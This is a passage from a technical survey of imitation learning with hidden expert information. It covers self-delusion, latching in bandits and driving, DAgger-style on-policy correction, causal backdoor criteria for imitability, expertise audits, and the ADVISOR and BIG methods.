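Dai and colleagues studied a similar case in models that answer questions about images. The teacher was a copy of the student that saw an enlarged crop of the relevant area, while the student saw the whole image. The crop contained no extra pixels, but the relevant area filled a median of 68% of the teacher's visual input and only 1.1% of the student's. The student could close this gap with a built-in zoom tool, much as the poor arithmetician could use the calculator.

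Before training, the student model used the zoom tool on every question. After training by one of four published methods, the students used it on between 7.1% and 58.7% of questions. They also answered yes to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than before. When Dai and colleagues forced them to zoom, they still found the right area, so training had made them zoom less often without removing the ability. The teacher answered immediately whatever the image contained, so averaging left that behavior intact, but its answers depended on details the students couldn't make out.

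### Whether the failure is silent

If a designer gives an assistant the calendar but forgets the list of public holidays, the averaged policy won't reveal the omission, because it averages over holidays as it does over any other unseen variable. The training loss may not reveal it either. A loss of 0.641 could come from a driver reacting to a tail light the camera can't see, or from one who sees only what the camera sees and brakes at random 34% of the time. Recordings of O and A alone can't distinguish the two, and Hossain and colleagues state that the mutual information can't be evaluated during training in their setting.

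The gap is easier to detect with access to the expert. ADVISOR trains an additional policy purely by imitation and measures how much it still differs from the expert in each situation. A large difference suggests that the expert is using information the learner lacks, although early in training it may only mean that the imitation policy needs more training.

Hossain and colleagues located the gap differently, by cutting off a small language model's attempts at mathematics problems partway through and letting the model continue with or without the reference solution. When the original attempt had gone wrong, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had been right, the figures were 99% and 95%, so the hidden information made little difference.

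The failure may also show in the learner's probabilities. A learner that gives each of three doors a probability of one third is clearly unsure, even though opening any one of them looks like a firm choice. Someone monitoring those probabilities could catch the problem, but would also raise false alarms over harmless variety, such as whether an email opens with "Hi" or "Hello". The wording of the answers is a worse guide. When Dai and colleagues masked the relevant part of an image, the trained students declined to answer far less often than the original model had. Someone who reads only the output will therefore miss the failure, but someone who can compare the learner with its expert can detect it.

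### When averaging does no harm

According to *RAIL*, there is no gap if the expert's action doesn't depend on its extra information once the learner's observation is known. For example, a driver may know who is in the back seat but stops at a red light regardless.

The same goes for hidden information that the learner can reconstruct. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that copying a fully informed expert is efficient under a "deterministic filter" condition, which roughly means that past observations and actions determine the hidden state. It also shows that copying can fail when observations are informative but leave some doubt about that state.

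A small amount of mutual information can still be harmful, because small mismatches can add up over a long task. *RAIL* cites a bound on the lost reward that is proportional to √ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the mismatch between the two policies and γ is the weight on future rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is no lower than the greatest possible loss until ε falls below about 0.00005. A large amount of mutual information may be harmless. If every unlocked door gave a reward of 2, the expert's choice would be just as hard to predict, but the learner would get as much reward as the expert.

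The averaged policy is also right when the goal is to predict experts rather than replace them. If 34% of real drivers brake in a given situation, a traffic simulator should show 34% of cars braking there.

An example in *PAST* (2026) shows that whether averaging does harm can depend on which situations the training covers. A student writes a string of ten binary digits by tossing a fair coin for each, and succeeds only if all ten are the same, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the student's finished string and recommends its last digit at every position. A teacher writing by this rule would always succeed. But the earlier digits give no clue to the last one, so the teacher's advice averages out to the coin toss the student already uses, and training changes nothing. If the student had trained on strings the teacher wrote, it would have learned to repeat its first digit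 and would have succeeded every time.

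## How an imitator mistakes its own guesses for evidence

When an imitator acts repeatedly, its earlier actions become part of what it observes. Suppose the office assistant without a calendar has just written that the budget meeting moved to Thursday, a guess that is right 30% of the time. The colleague asks whether that is certain. In the training examples, people who wrote "Thursday" had just seen it in the calendar, so they confirmed it when asked. The assistant imitates them and confirms it too, treating its own guess as evidence that the meeting is on Thursday.

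*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion, because the model draws conclusions from its own action as if the expert had chosen it.

### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. Let θ be the value of the hidden information U, which here is the number of the box with the prize. Let a be the box the player opens and o what the player finds inside.

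Someone who watches the expert without knowing θ gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The observer now predicts a prize with certainty, and is right every time.

When the same model plays instead of watching, it gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks one at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it again predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is one half, so half of these predictions are wrong.

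More recordings of the expert wouldn't help, because the model already predicts experts perfectly and no recording shows an expert opening the box with the frog.

### Seeing an action and choosing one

If you see your neighbours leaving home with umbrellas, you have some reason to expect rain, but you learn nothing about the weather by taking an umbrella because a coin landed heads. Conditioning means updating on an action as something observed, as with the neighbours, including what it suggests about the reasons behind it. Taking an umbrella because of the coin toss is an intervention, usually written do(a). An intervention sets the action from outside, so it can affect what happens next but is no evidence about what came before.

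After an action and its result, the two approaches give different probabilities for θ:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · **P(a | θ)** · P(o | θ, a)

Intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor in bold is the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. The formula should include it when the expert acted, but omit it when the learner acted without knowing θ. In the prize-or-frog game, omitting it keeps each box's probability of holding the prize at one half until the player looks inside. Both formulas include P(o | θ, a), so the player still learns everything the result shows. If there is a frog in box 1, the prize is in box 2.

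The two formulas give the same result if the learner already knows θ, and nearly the same result if its observations reveal θ almost completely. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to do little harm in such domains.

The correction also depends on which event causes the other. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The player's choice now determines where the prize is. A table of choices and prize locations would look the same in both games, so you can't tell from the table alone which formula is right.

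Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system so that a person's own movements aren't mistaken for outside events. Researchers suspect this is why people can't tickle themselves.

### Drawing a new guess after each result

With the factor removed, the probability of the learner's next action a′ is

P(a′ | do(a), o) = Σ_θ P(a′ | θ) · P(θ | do(a), o)

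This is still an averaged policy, but only results can change its weights. The learner can easily sample from it by drawing a value of θ from the current probabilities and doing what the expert would do if that value were true. This procedure is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. A player who draws "box 1" and finds a frog gives box 1 no weight in the next draw, and so opens box 2. Ortega and colleagues note that such a learner converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

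The correction doesn't fix the other problems with averaging. The learner still takes only actions that the expert might take, so it never listens for the tiger. It also draws a new value at every step, so on the line from −10 to 10 it would still wander back and forth until it saw one of the ends.

### Five arms and noisy feedback

The difference between the formulas grows over a long sequence. Ortega and colleagues used a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, called arms, with unknown payouts. The best of five arms pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

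Suppose a learner happens to start with arm 3 and gets nothing, three times in a row. The probability it then gives to arm 3 being the best follows from the two formulas:

| Failures on arm 3 | Own pulls count as evidence | Own pulls don't count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

Each failure divides the odds that arm 3 is the best arm, relative to any other arm, by three. But an expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any other given arm, so when the learner counts its own pull as an expert's choice, it multiplies those odds by six. The odds therefore double with each failure, and the learner becomes more confident in arm 3.

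Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the learner counted its own pulls as evidence, one run stayed on arm 3 for 19 rounds and won five times, another mostly repeated arm 2, and the third found the best arm. When the learner didn't count its pulls as evidence, all three runs tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar game much more thoroughly, with 2,000 steps per trial and 100 trials at each setting. In each trial, one of the five arms is correct. The expert usually pulls that arm, but with probability ε_exp it pulls another at random. After each pull, the learner gets a plus or a minus indicating whether the arm was correct, but the sign is wrong with probability ε_obs.

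Both learners had the full history of pulls and signs. The off-policy learner, which represents behaviour cloning on recorded histories, counted its own pulls as evidence, but the on-policy learner didn't. Swamy and colleagues calculated the probabilities directly instead of training networks, so the results can't be due to a lack of training data.

The on-policy learner matched the expert except at ε_obs = 0.5, where the signs carried no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert at some settings, but at others it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it even after 2,000 steps of feedback, which succeeds in one trial out of five. Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching". A slight change in either error rate could turn success into failure.

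The transitions follow from how the learner updates its beliefs after each pull. Suppose it pulls an arm and gets a minus. Counting its own pull as an expert's choice multiplies the odds of that arm against any other by 4(1 − ε_exp)/ε_exp, and the minus multiplies them by ε_obs/(1 − ε_obs). If the product of these two factors is above 1, the learner becomes more confident in the arm despite the minus.

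Bagnell's lecture slides *Learning by Cheating* show single runs of 100 pulls that fit this calculation. In the first, the expert erred 1% of the time and the signs were always right, so one minus ruled an arm out. The learner switched to the correct arm on its second pull. When 5% of the signs were wrong, a pull multiplied the odds by 396 and a minus divided them by only 19. The learner pulled the same wrong arm 98 times out of 100. When the expert's error rate was then raised to 20%, a pull multiplied the odds by only 16, while a minus still divided them by 19. The learner tried several arms and settled on the correct one.

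A less reliable expert can therefore be a better teacher here, because its choices are weaker evidence and the learner has less reason to trust its own guesses when it mistakes them for the expert's choices. Swamy and colleagues found that, across their settings, the off-policy learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback noise as the expert's error rate rose.

### When a longer history helps

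Swamy and colleagues proved that an on-policy learner can match the expert's average performance in the long run under two main conditions. The first is identifiability: a long enough history reveals what the learner needs to know about the hidden information. A bandit with ε_obs = 0.5 fails this condition, and so does a hidden fact that changes at every step and affects only one action. The second is recoverability: the expert could recover from any single mistake after losing only a limited amount of performance. Driving off a cliff fails this condition because it ruins every remaining step, while a wrong pull on a bandit ruins only one. The learner must also be able to represent a policy that uses the history.

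Let H be the most performance a learner can lose while recovering from a mistake. An on-policy learner's long-run average performance gap is at most H times the mismatch with the expert that remains in the long run. Early mistakes don't affect this bound, which matters because a learner that doesn't yet know θ will certainly make some. The off-policy bound instead adds up the mismatches from every step, including the early ones.

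That sum can be large even if the mismatch at each step shrinks to zero. In one of their examples, a learner falls off a cliff at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and earns nothing afterwards. At step 99 its risk of falling is only 1%, but its chance of still being on the cliff afterwards is also only 1%.

Swamy and colleagues then trained neural networks on two simulated running robots. In the first task, a robot called HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed chosen at random for each episode. The expert knew the target, while the learner knew only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Behaviour cloning did worse when the network received the last five states and four actions than when it received only the current state, even though the history should have helped by showing how the too-fast or too-slow signal changed as the robot sped up or slowed down. DAgger's performance did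 not drop sharply when history was added, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without.

The second task used a four-legged robot called Ant and gave the learner the target speed at step 200. History again made behaviour cloning worse and reduced DAgger's errors. Every method improved after step 200, but the on-policy ones improved most. Each method had four training runs and the histories were short, so the results support the direction of the theory's predictions better than its long-run guarantees.

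### Repeated actions in driving

Engineers saw latching in self-driving vehicles long before this analysis. In a 2005 paper that Bagnell quotes, LeCun, Muller and others explained that they decided against giving an off-road robot's network several successive frames because the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle so well that the robot "would simply turn in circles". Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale warned in 2018 that a network that sees its own past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down, and so never stop. In 2019, Codevilla and co-workers described an "inertia problem", in which a car that has stopped at a red light tends to stay stopped.

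Bagnell's example is a classifier that decides at each moment whether to change lanes. One of its inputs is the previous decision, and it reaches 99% accuracy on human data because people rarely change their minds from one moment to the next. On the road, one mistaken "yes" leads to more, and the car never abandons the manoeuvre.

These failures can also occur without hidden information. Even when the camera shows everything the driver used, a network may copy the previous action because that is an easy way to predict the next one. Latching is therefore a reason to suspect self-delusion but doesn't prove it.

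### Correcting the learner on its own path

On-policy correction removes the unwanted factor without anyone writing down the formula. In each round of DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels every situation that came up, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. In early rounds, the expert may also take over for a fraction of the steps so that a poor learner doesn't spend all its time in useless situations. After the last round, the designer keeps the version that does best on a validation test.

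In a two-turn version of prize-or-frog, suppose the learner picks box 1 at random. In half of these training games it finds the frog, and the expert, who knows where the prize is, tells it to open box 2. The learner's own choices are no longer correlated with the position of the prize, so a network that fits these data stops treating them as evidence of where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues describe a similar scheme called counterfactual teaching. The learner gives a probability to each action and draws one. The expert then reveals the action it would have taken, and the learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. The game continues from the learner's action, not the expert's. For observations, the learner trains on what actually happened, which they call factual teaching. They proved that, for a sufficiently flexible learner, this training leads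 to the intervention formula.

The two methods have different purposes. DAgger was designed to stop small errors from compounding, and that benefit shrinks if a learner can reproduce the expert's probabilities exactly. Ortega and colleagues argue that when the expert has information the learner can't see, the bias remains no matter how flexible the learner is or how many recordings it has.

This is harder to do with recordings alone. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recording but the learner picks box 2. The recording doesn't show what would happen next. A designer could switch to one that begins with box 2, but the expert opened box 2 there because it contained the prize. The learner would find a prize whichever box it picked, so the original delusion would remain. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden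 information.

On-policy correction takes expert time. To teach a computer to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues had a person label about 1,000 images per round with the correct steering. Each round was one lap, which took a little over three minutes at five steering decisions a second. After 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes of labelling, the learner no longer fell off the track, while plain behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps. But this was a single track at a fixed speed. A real car would need far more labels, and the learner would have to make its mistakes on a road.

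Labels are much easier to get when the expert is a program. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small language models to fix software bugs, with a larger model labelling every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, the students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best other training method compared. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant in which the student starts a task and the expert model finishes it. Both methods were mainly meant to prevent compounding errors. Li and colleagues' expert saw the same history as the student, so their gains don't show whether the method cures self-delusion.

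The correction also leaves the expert's advice unchanged. In *RAIL*'s grid task, where only the teacher could see the target, DAgger still usually failed.

### Self-delusion in language models

A language model's earlier words are its own actions, while the user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which the user writes the first and third words and the model writes the second. To predict the fourth, the model should use the user's words, but not its own, as evidence about what the user knows or intends. Ordinary next-word prediction treats both as evidence. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers.

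*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic example. A model that can't identify a research paper's author guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so the model then continues as if Maxwell were the confirmed author.

Douglas and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of self-delusion, though with a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) and a game instead of text. A padlock has 15 switches, and the player flips one per turn until they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code never change, while the last five are random in each game. The model imitated experts who knew the whole code, so it learned that the lock opens once a player has finished setting the last five switches. When the model played, it had to guess those settings but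 still predicted success. The divergence between its predicted chance of success and the true chance was 1.39, where zero means no delusion.

They then trained the model further on its own games, marking as failures the games where it hadn't found the code. The divergence fell to 0.18. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training had mainly made the model less overconfident in its guesses. A model trained without expert games got 0.05%, so the first model had still learned a great deal from the demonstrations.

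No expert was involved in this second stage, but the data included the results of the model's guesses. Training on a record of a guess followed by a failure corrects the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model which learns from its own text will only confirm its delusions, and that warning applies when a guess is followed by more text that assumes it was right.

Douglas and colleagues named full-scale language models as the next step, but there are still few tests of self-delusion in them. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 study related effects and don't vary what the expert knew.

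Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. They then planted wrong answers in the model's record of its earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, even if it had more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, but merely prompting models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning. It resembles self-delusion in that a model's own output changes what it does next, but here the models had all the information they needed. A likelier explanation is that a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more of them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon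 Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a simpler count, which went up by one each time, where they had failed to keep the running total.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of language-model agents and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because an agent may repeat a failed search for many reasons.

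Bandit experiments come closer to the original problem. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) showed models a history of randomly chosen pulls on ten arms, with the last pull repeated up to 100 times. Because the pulls were random, how often an arm appeared was no guide to how good it was. A model with 2 billion parameters nevertheless chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of the rewards it had given. A model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time, but it still settled too early on the best arm it had tried. Schmied and colleagues connect the smaller model's tendency to behaviour cloning, in which a model copies past actions.

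Two other papers report models that stick with early choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models almost always began with the first of two equally good arms, and early wins then kept them there. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on bandit tasks and found that, within an episode, they chose the best arm either almost always or very rarely. Both patterns look like latching, but a player that overvalues early rewards would behave the same way. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a model identical pulls and payouts, and telling it in one case that an informed expert chose the arms and in the other that the model itself chose them at random. A model free of self-delusion should trust the repeated arm more in the first case.

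## When imitation is possible despite hidden information

On-policy correction takes a lot of effort and can still fail, so a designer would like to know before training whether copying can work. The designer can sometimes determine this by combining recordings with assumptions about what causes what, but not from recordings alone.

### Causal diagrams and the backdoor test

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the drone footage example from Zhang and colleagues, O is the speeds and positions of the cars, U is the tail light of the car in front, and A is the driver's acceleration. O and U both affect A, so each has an arrow to it. Y is how well the driver does, which depends on all three, so A, O and U each have an arrow to Y. The footage doesn't include Y, and the designer assumes that the driver does well.

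Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if some policy produces the same distribution of Y as the expert. The policy may use only the learner's observations, and the designer must be able to work it out from the recordings. Their test, the π-backdoor criterion, starts by deleting every arrow that leaves A. This removes the action's effects, so any remaining connection between A and Y must come from something that influences both. The designer then looks for a set Z of the learner's observations that blocks every remaining path between A and Y. Holding a variable fixed blocks any path on which it is a common cause or an intermediate link. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert by following P(A | Z), which behaviour cloning can estimate. If no such set exists, the performance isn't imitable.

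The tail-light diagram fails the test because the path A ← U → Y remains after the deletion. The learner can't see the tail light, U, so it can't hold U fixed.

Now suppose that drivers brake at a red light in front of them purely out of habit, and that only speeds, positions and acceleration affect how well they do. The arrow from U to Y disappears, every remaining path between A and Y runs through O, and the diagram passes with Z = O. The formulas for the expert's performance show why:

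Passes: P(y) = Σ P(o) · P(a | o) · P(y | o, a)

Fails: P(y) = Σ P(o, u) · P(a | o, u) · P(y | o, u, a)

Each sum runs over all values of the variables other than y. A learner that follows P(a | o) reproduces every factor in the first formula. In the second formula, it has to replace P(a | o, u) with P(a | o), so it brakes as often as the driver but at the wrong times. A learner that passes is still no better than the driver, because it also copies the needless braking.

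The criterion is necessary and sufficient, but only relative to the diagram. A pass guarantees a match in every possible world that fits the diagram, however strong or weak each arrow is. If the test fails, no policy worked out from the recordings is guaranteed to match the expert in all of those worlds, though one may still do so in the real world. The test also doesn't measure how much the hidden information matters, so a tail light that matters once a year fails it just as one that matters every minute does. Zhang and colleagues show that the actual frequencies in the recordings can sometimes rule out the worlds where imitation would fail, so that imitation succeeds even though the diagram alone doesn't guarantee it.

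A pass is reliable only if the assumption behind each missing arrow is correct. We can't use the drone footage to check that the tail light has no effect on Y, because the footage shows neither the tail light nor Y. Someone who understands driving has to make that judgement.

### Several actions in a row

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example of hidden information that the learner can reconstruct. A driver looks ahead and hears the horns of cars behind and to the side. The learner has no microphone, but it has cameras facing in all three directions. In the paper's toy version, each view is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the horn sounds when the three views add up to an odd number, and the driver should react exactly when it sounds. A learner with all three cameras can work out whether the horn is sounding, so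 it can score a perfect 1. Without the side camera, the learner can't tell from the other two views whether the sum is odd, so every policy scores 0.5.

That example has only one decision. With several, an early mistake can spoil a later action that the learner copies perfectly. Suppose two hidden coins each land on 0 or 1, and the goal is to make two plays that differ if the second coin is 1 and match if it is 0. The expert sees the first coin and plays its value. A public signal then shows 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert plays that value too, so it always wins. The learner can't see the first coin, so it has to guess the first play. Even if it copies the second play perfectly, it wins only half the time, and no other policy does better.

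An older backdoor criterion for sequences wrongly accepts this example because it does not account for how the learner's second play will respond to the signal. Kumor and colleagues instead work backwards. They test the last action as if it were the only one, redraw the diagram with the learner's rule in place of the expert's, and then test the action before it.

An action also passes if it no longer affects Y once the learner's later rules are in place. For example, a driver may choose a lane because of a traffic report on the radio, then follow road signs into the exit lane. If only reaching the exit matters, a learner that can't hear the radio may start in the wrong lane and still match the driver. But its later choice must depend on the signs, not on its starting lane.

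### Long tasks and misleading sensors

This test is impractical for a task with a thousand steps because the set of observations to consider grows with every step. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, assume that influences last only a few steps and that the same diagram describes every step. They can then solve the problem for one short window and reuse the solution as the window moves along the task.

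One test uses a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, which has to cross a maze in the wind. The expert observes which way the robot is facing. The learner doesn't, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. When two causes affect the same variable, holding that variable fixed makes the causes statistically dependent. For example, if the compass reads east while the robot faces north, the wind is probably blowing. A learner that relies on the compass therefore ties its movements to the wind pattern in the recordings, so the causal methods leave the compass out.

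The table shows how often each learner reached the goal after the hidden conditions changed. The second robot is a humanoid that faces ground tremors instead of wind and has a vibration sensor instead of the compass.

| Maze | Expert | Cloning with every sensor | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% |
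| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Causal SQIL is a form of reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the learner's own. It handles compounding errors better than cloning does, but the learner has to act in the environment during training. Even the expert usually failed in the last row, so the differences there mean little.

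When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, learners that used the compass did about as well as those that didn't, and sometimes better, so an ordinary validation test would have missed the problem. Tagor and colleagues gave the causal methods a correct diagram, so the results show how valuable that knowledge is but not how to get it. The match with the expert is also only approximate, because the robot's hidden orientation violates the criterion for exact imitation.

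### Noisy measurements

Often the learner has a poor measurement of what the expert acted on. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider doctors who respond to a patient's vital signs and lactate level, while the learner gets the vital signs and a noisy lactate reading. A learner that uses the reading may make mistakes in a hospital with different equipment. One that ignores it still depends on how lactate is related to vital signs, which can also vary between hospitals.

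The CausIL method therefore weights each possible lactate level u by P(u), its frequency among patients in general, and then picks the most common action under that weighting. Behaviour cloning instead weights u by P(u | s), where s is the patient's vital signs.

The learner never observes u, but it can calculate this average from two separate clues, the noisy reading and the patient's previous vital signs. Suppose lactate is either high or normal, and compare two groups of patients with the same current vital signs but different earlier ones. In the first group, 40% have a high reading and doctors step up treatment for 45%. In the second, the figures are 60% and 65%. Both percentages are linear in the true share of patients with high lactate, so the treatment percentage is 5 points above the high-reading percentage whatever that share is. Suppose 30% of all patients have a high reading.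 If everyone had these current vital signs, doctors would step up treatment for 35% of all patients.

CausIL would therefore not step up treatment. If the two groups were equally common, behaviour cloning would step it up, because doctors did so in 55% of the recordings. Cloning's choice matches the doctors' more often in the original hospital, but CausIL's policy doesn't depend on the equipment or on how lactate and vital signs are correlated.

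Bo and Ghassami tested the method on real intensive-care measurements with simulated doctors' decisions. When they changed the mix of patients or the measurement errors, CausIL's error was lower and steadier than that of either kind of cloning. The experiment can't show whether real doctors' decisions meet the method's assumptions, one of which is that earlier vital signs affect a decision only through current vital signs and lactate.

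### Disturbances that nobody sees

Some hidden causes are invisible to the expert as well, and they can mislead the learner. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a learner that doesn't know the season may conclude that higher prices sell more tickets.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, combine both kinds of hidden cause. Their pricing expert knows about seasons and events that the data leave out. Operating costs, which the expert doesn't know when setting the profit margin, then push the actual price up or down. The recorded action is the expert's choice plus noise:

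Aₜ = πᴱ(Oₜ, Uₜ) + noiseₜ

A history of earlier prices helps the learner infer the season, but recent prices also reflect the current noise, which the learner then copies. If the noise lasts less than k steps, history from at least k steps back is unaffected by it. Economists call this older history an instrument, meaning a variable that helps predict the learner's input but has no connection to the noise. The method, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate recent histories and actions from older histories. It then trains a policy on the generated data so that the policy's errors average to zero given the older history.

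In simulated ticket pricing, behaviour cloning did little better than random choice, with or without history, while DML-IL came closest to the expert. A method that removed the noise but did not infer the season performed between the two. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL no longer outperformed that method, because prices from that far back carry little information about the current season.

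The designer needs to know roughly how long the noise lasts, and the noise must affect the action only by being added to it. Shao and colleagues warn that the second condition often fails in healthcare. The resulting policy also treats the actions in the history as the expert's, so self-delusion can still occur.

### Testing recordings for expert information

A statistical test can sometimes reveal an information gap, but only if the data include outcomes as well as O and A. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test for experts whose decisions amount to predictions, such as whether a patient will need hospital care.

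The test pairs cases that look identical in the recorded data. Within each pair, it swaps the expert's two decisions with probability one half, then counts the errors across all pairs. It repeats this many times. If the expert used nothing useful beyond the recorded data, the swapped versions should have fewer errors than the original about as often as they have more. If the original has fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, the expert had other information.

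The test's null hypothesis is that Y is independent of A given O. When predictions don't affect the outcome, the π-backdoor criterion with Z = O requires the same condition. The test therefore does not detect hidden information that influences the expert but is unrelated to the outcome, and such information is also harmless to a learner that copies the expert.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct in hindsight. Admitting only the patients who scored above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, while the doctors caught 99%.

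The doctors still had information that the score lacks. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a thousand times. One possible explanation is that the doctors asked about blood thinners, which the score leaves out. So an expert can be less accurate than a formula and still know things that a learner with the formula's inputs doesn't.

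The test is hard to apply to rich data such as camera images, because two frames are almost never identical, and pairing similar frames requires assuming that the expert treats similar cases similarly. It also doesn't allow for decisions that change the outcome, such as braking. Even in the hospital, admission could affect the measured outcome, because it makes urgent treatment possible and urgent treatment counted as a serious outcome. This problem is smaller because a different specialist usually decided on that treatment and readmissions within 30 days also counted, but it may not be gone entirely.

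Later work relaxes the need for near-identical pairs. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) groups cases that a chosen set of algorithms can't tell apart, then uses human judgement in the groups where it improves predictions. An improvement may now mean that the expert has extra information, a decision rule that none of the chosen algorithms can represent, or both (*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2024). A more capable learner could make up for a missing rule but not for missing information.

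### Using reward where copying fails

If copying won't work, the designer has to add something to the demonstrations. ADVISOR, the method from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, adds a reward. For each situation, the training loss is

w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement-learning loss), where w = exp(−α · d)

Here d is the divergence between the expert's policy and an auxiliary policy that ADVISOR trains purely by imitation. The designer sets α, which controls how quickly the weight on imitation falls as d grows.

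If the expert always takes one particular action, the weight on imitation, w, is the auxiliary policy's probability of that action raised to the power α. In the four-door version of Poisoned Doors, that probability is one third, so with α = 4 the weight is 1/81 and the learner relies almost entirely on reward. If the auxiliary policy predicts the expert's action with 99% probability, the weight is 0.96.

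In the dark maze with a light switch, where imitation had scored 0.11, ADVISOR scored 0.45. In a similar maze with lava, it scored 0.8, while every other type of method scored 0. The results were more mixed in detailed simulations of homes. When the task was to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the task was to find a type of object, ADVISOR finished slightly behind reinforcement learning, at 29.9% against 31.6%, but it learned faster and led by 22.7% to 11.1% after a tenth of the training.

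ADVISOR needs a reward and an environment where the learner can practise. Most versions also need an expert that can label any situation the learner reaches, although one version works from recorded demonstrations. These requirements are easy to meet in navigation, where a program can compute the shortest path from anywhere. The paper lists language and interactive robotics as areas where ADVISOR still needs testing.

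### Using a prior where there is no reward

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* relies on a reward, which many tasks don't have. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* introduces BIG, a method that infers a reward from the demonstrations and adds an assumption about actions the expert never took.

BIG first applies inverse reinforcement learning, taking into account that the expert knew the hidden fact. Otherwise, choices forced by circumstances can look like preferences. In one test, the expert had to take an unpleasant route 90% of the time because the better one was closed. A version of the method that ignored the closures inferred the wrong preferences and learned a worse policy.

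The designer then sets the reward for exploratory actions, such as listening for the tiger, to k times the highest possible reward. They choose k according to how heavily they think exploration should be penalized. Finally, BIG looks for the policy with the highest expected reward given the remaining uncertainty.

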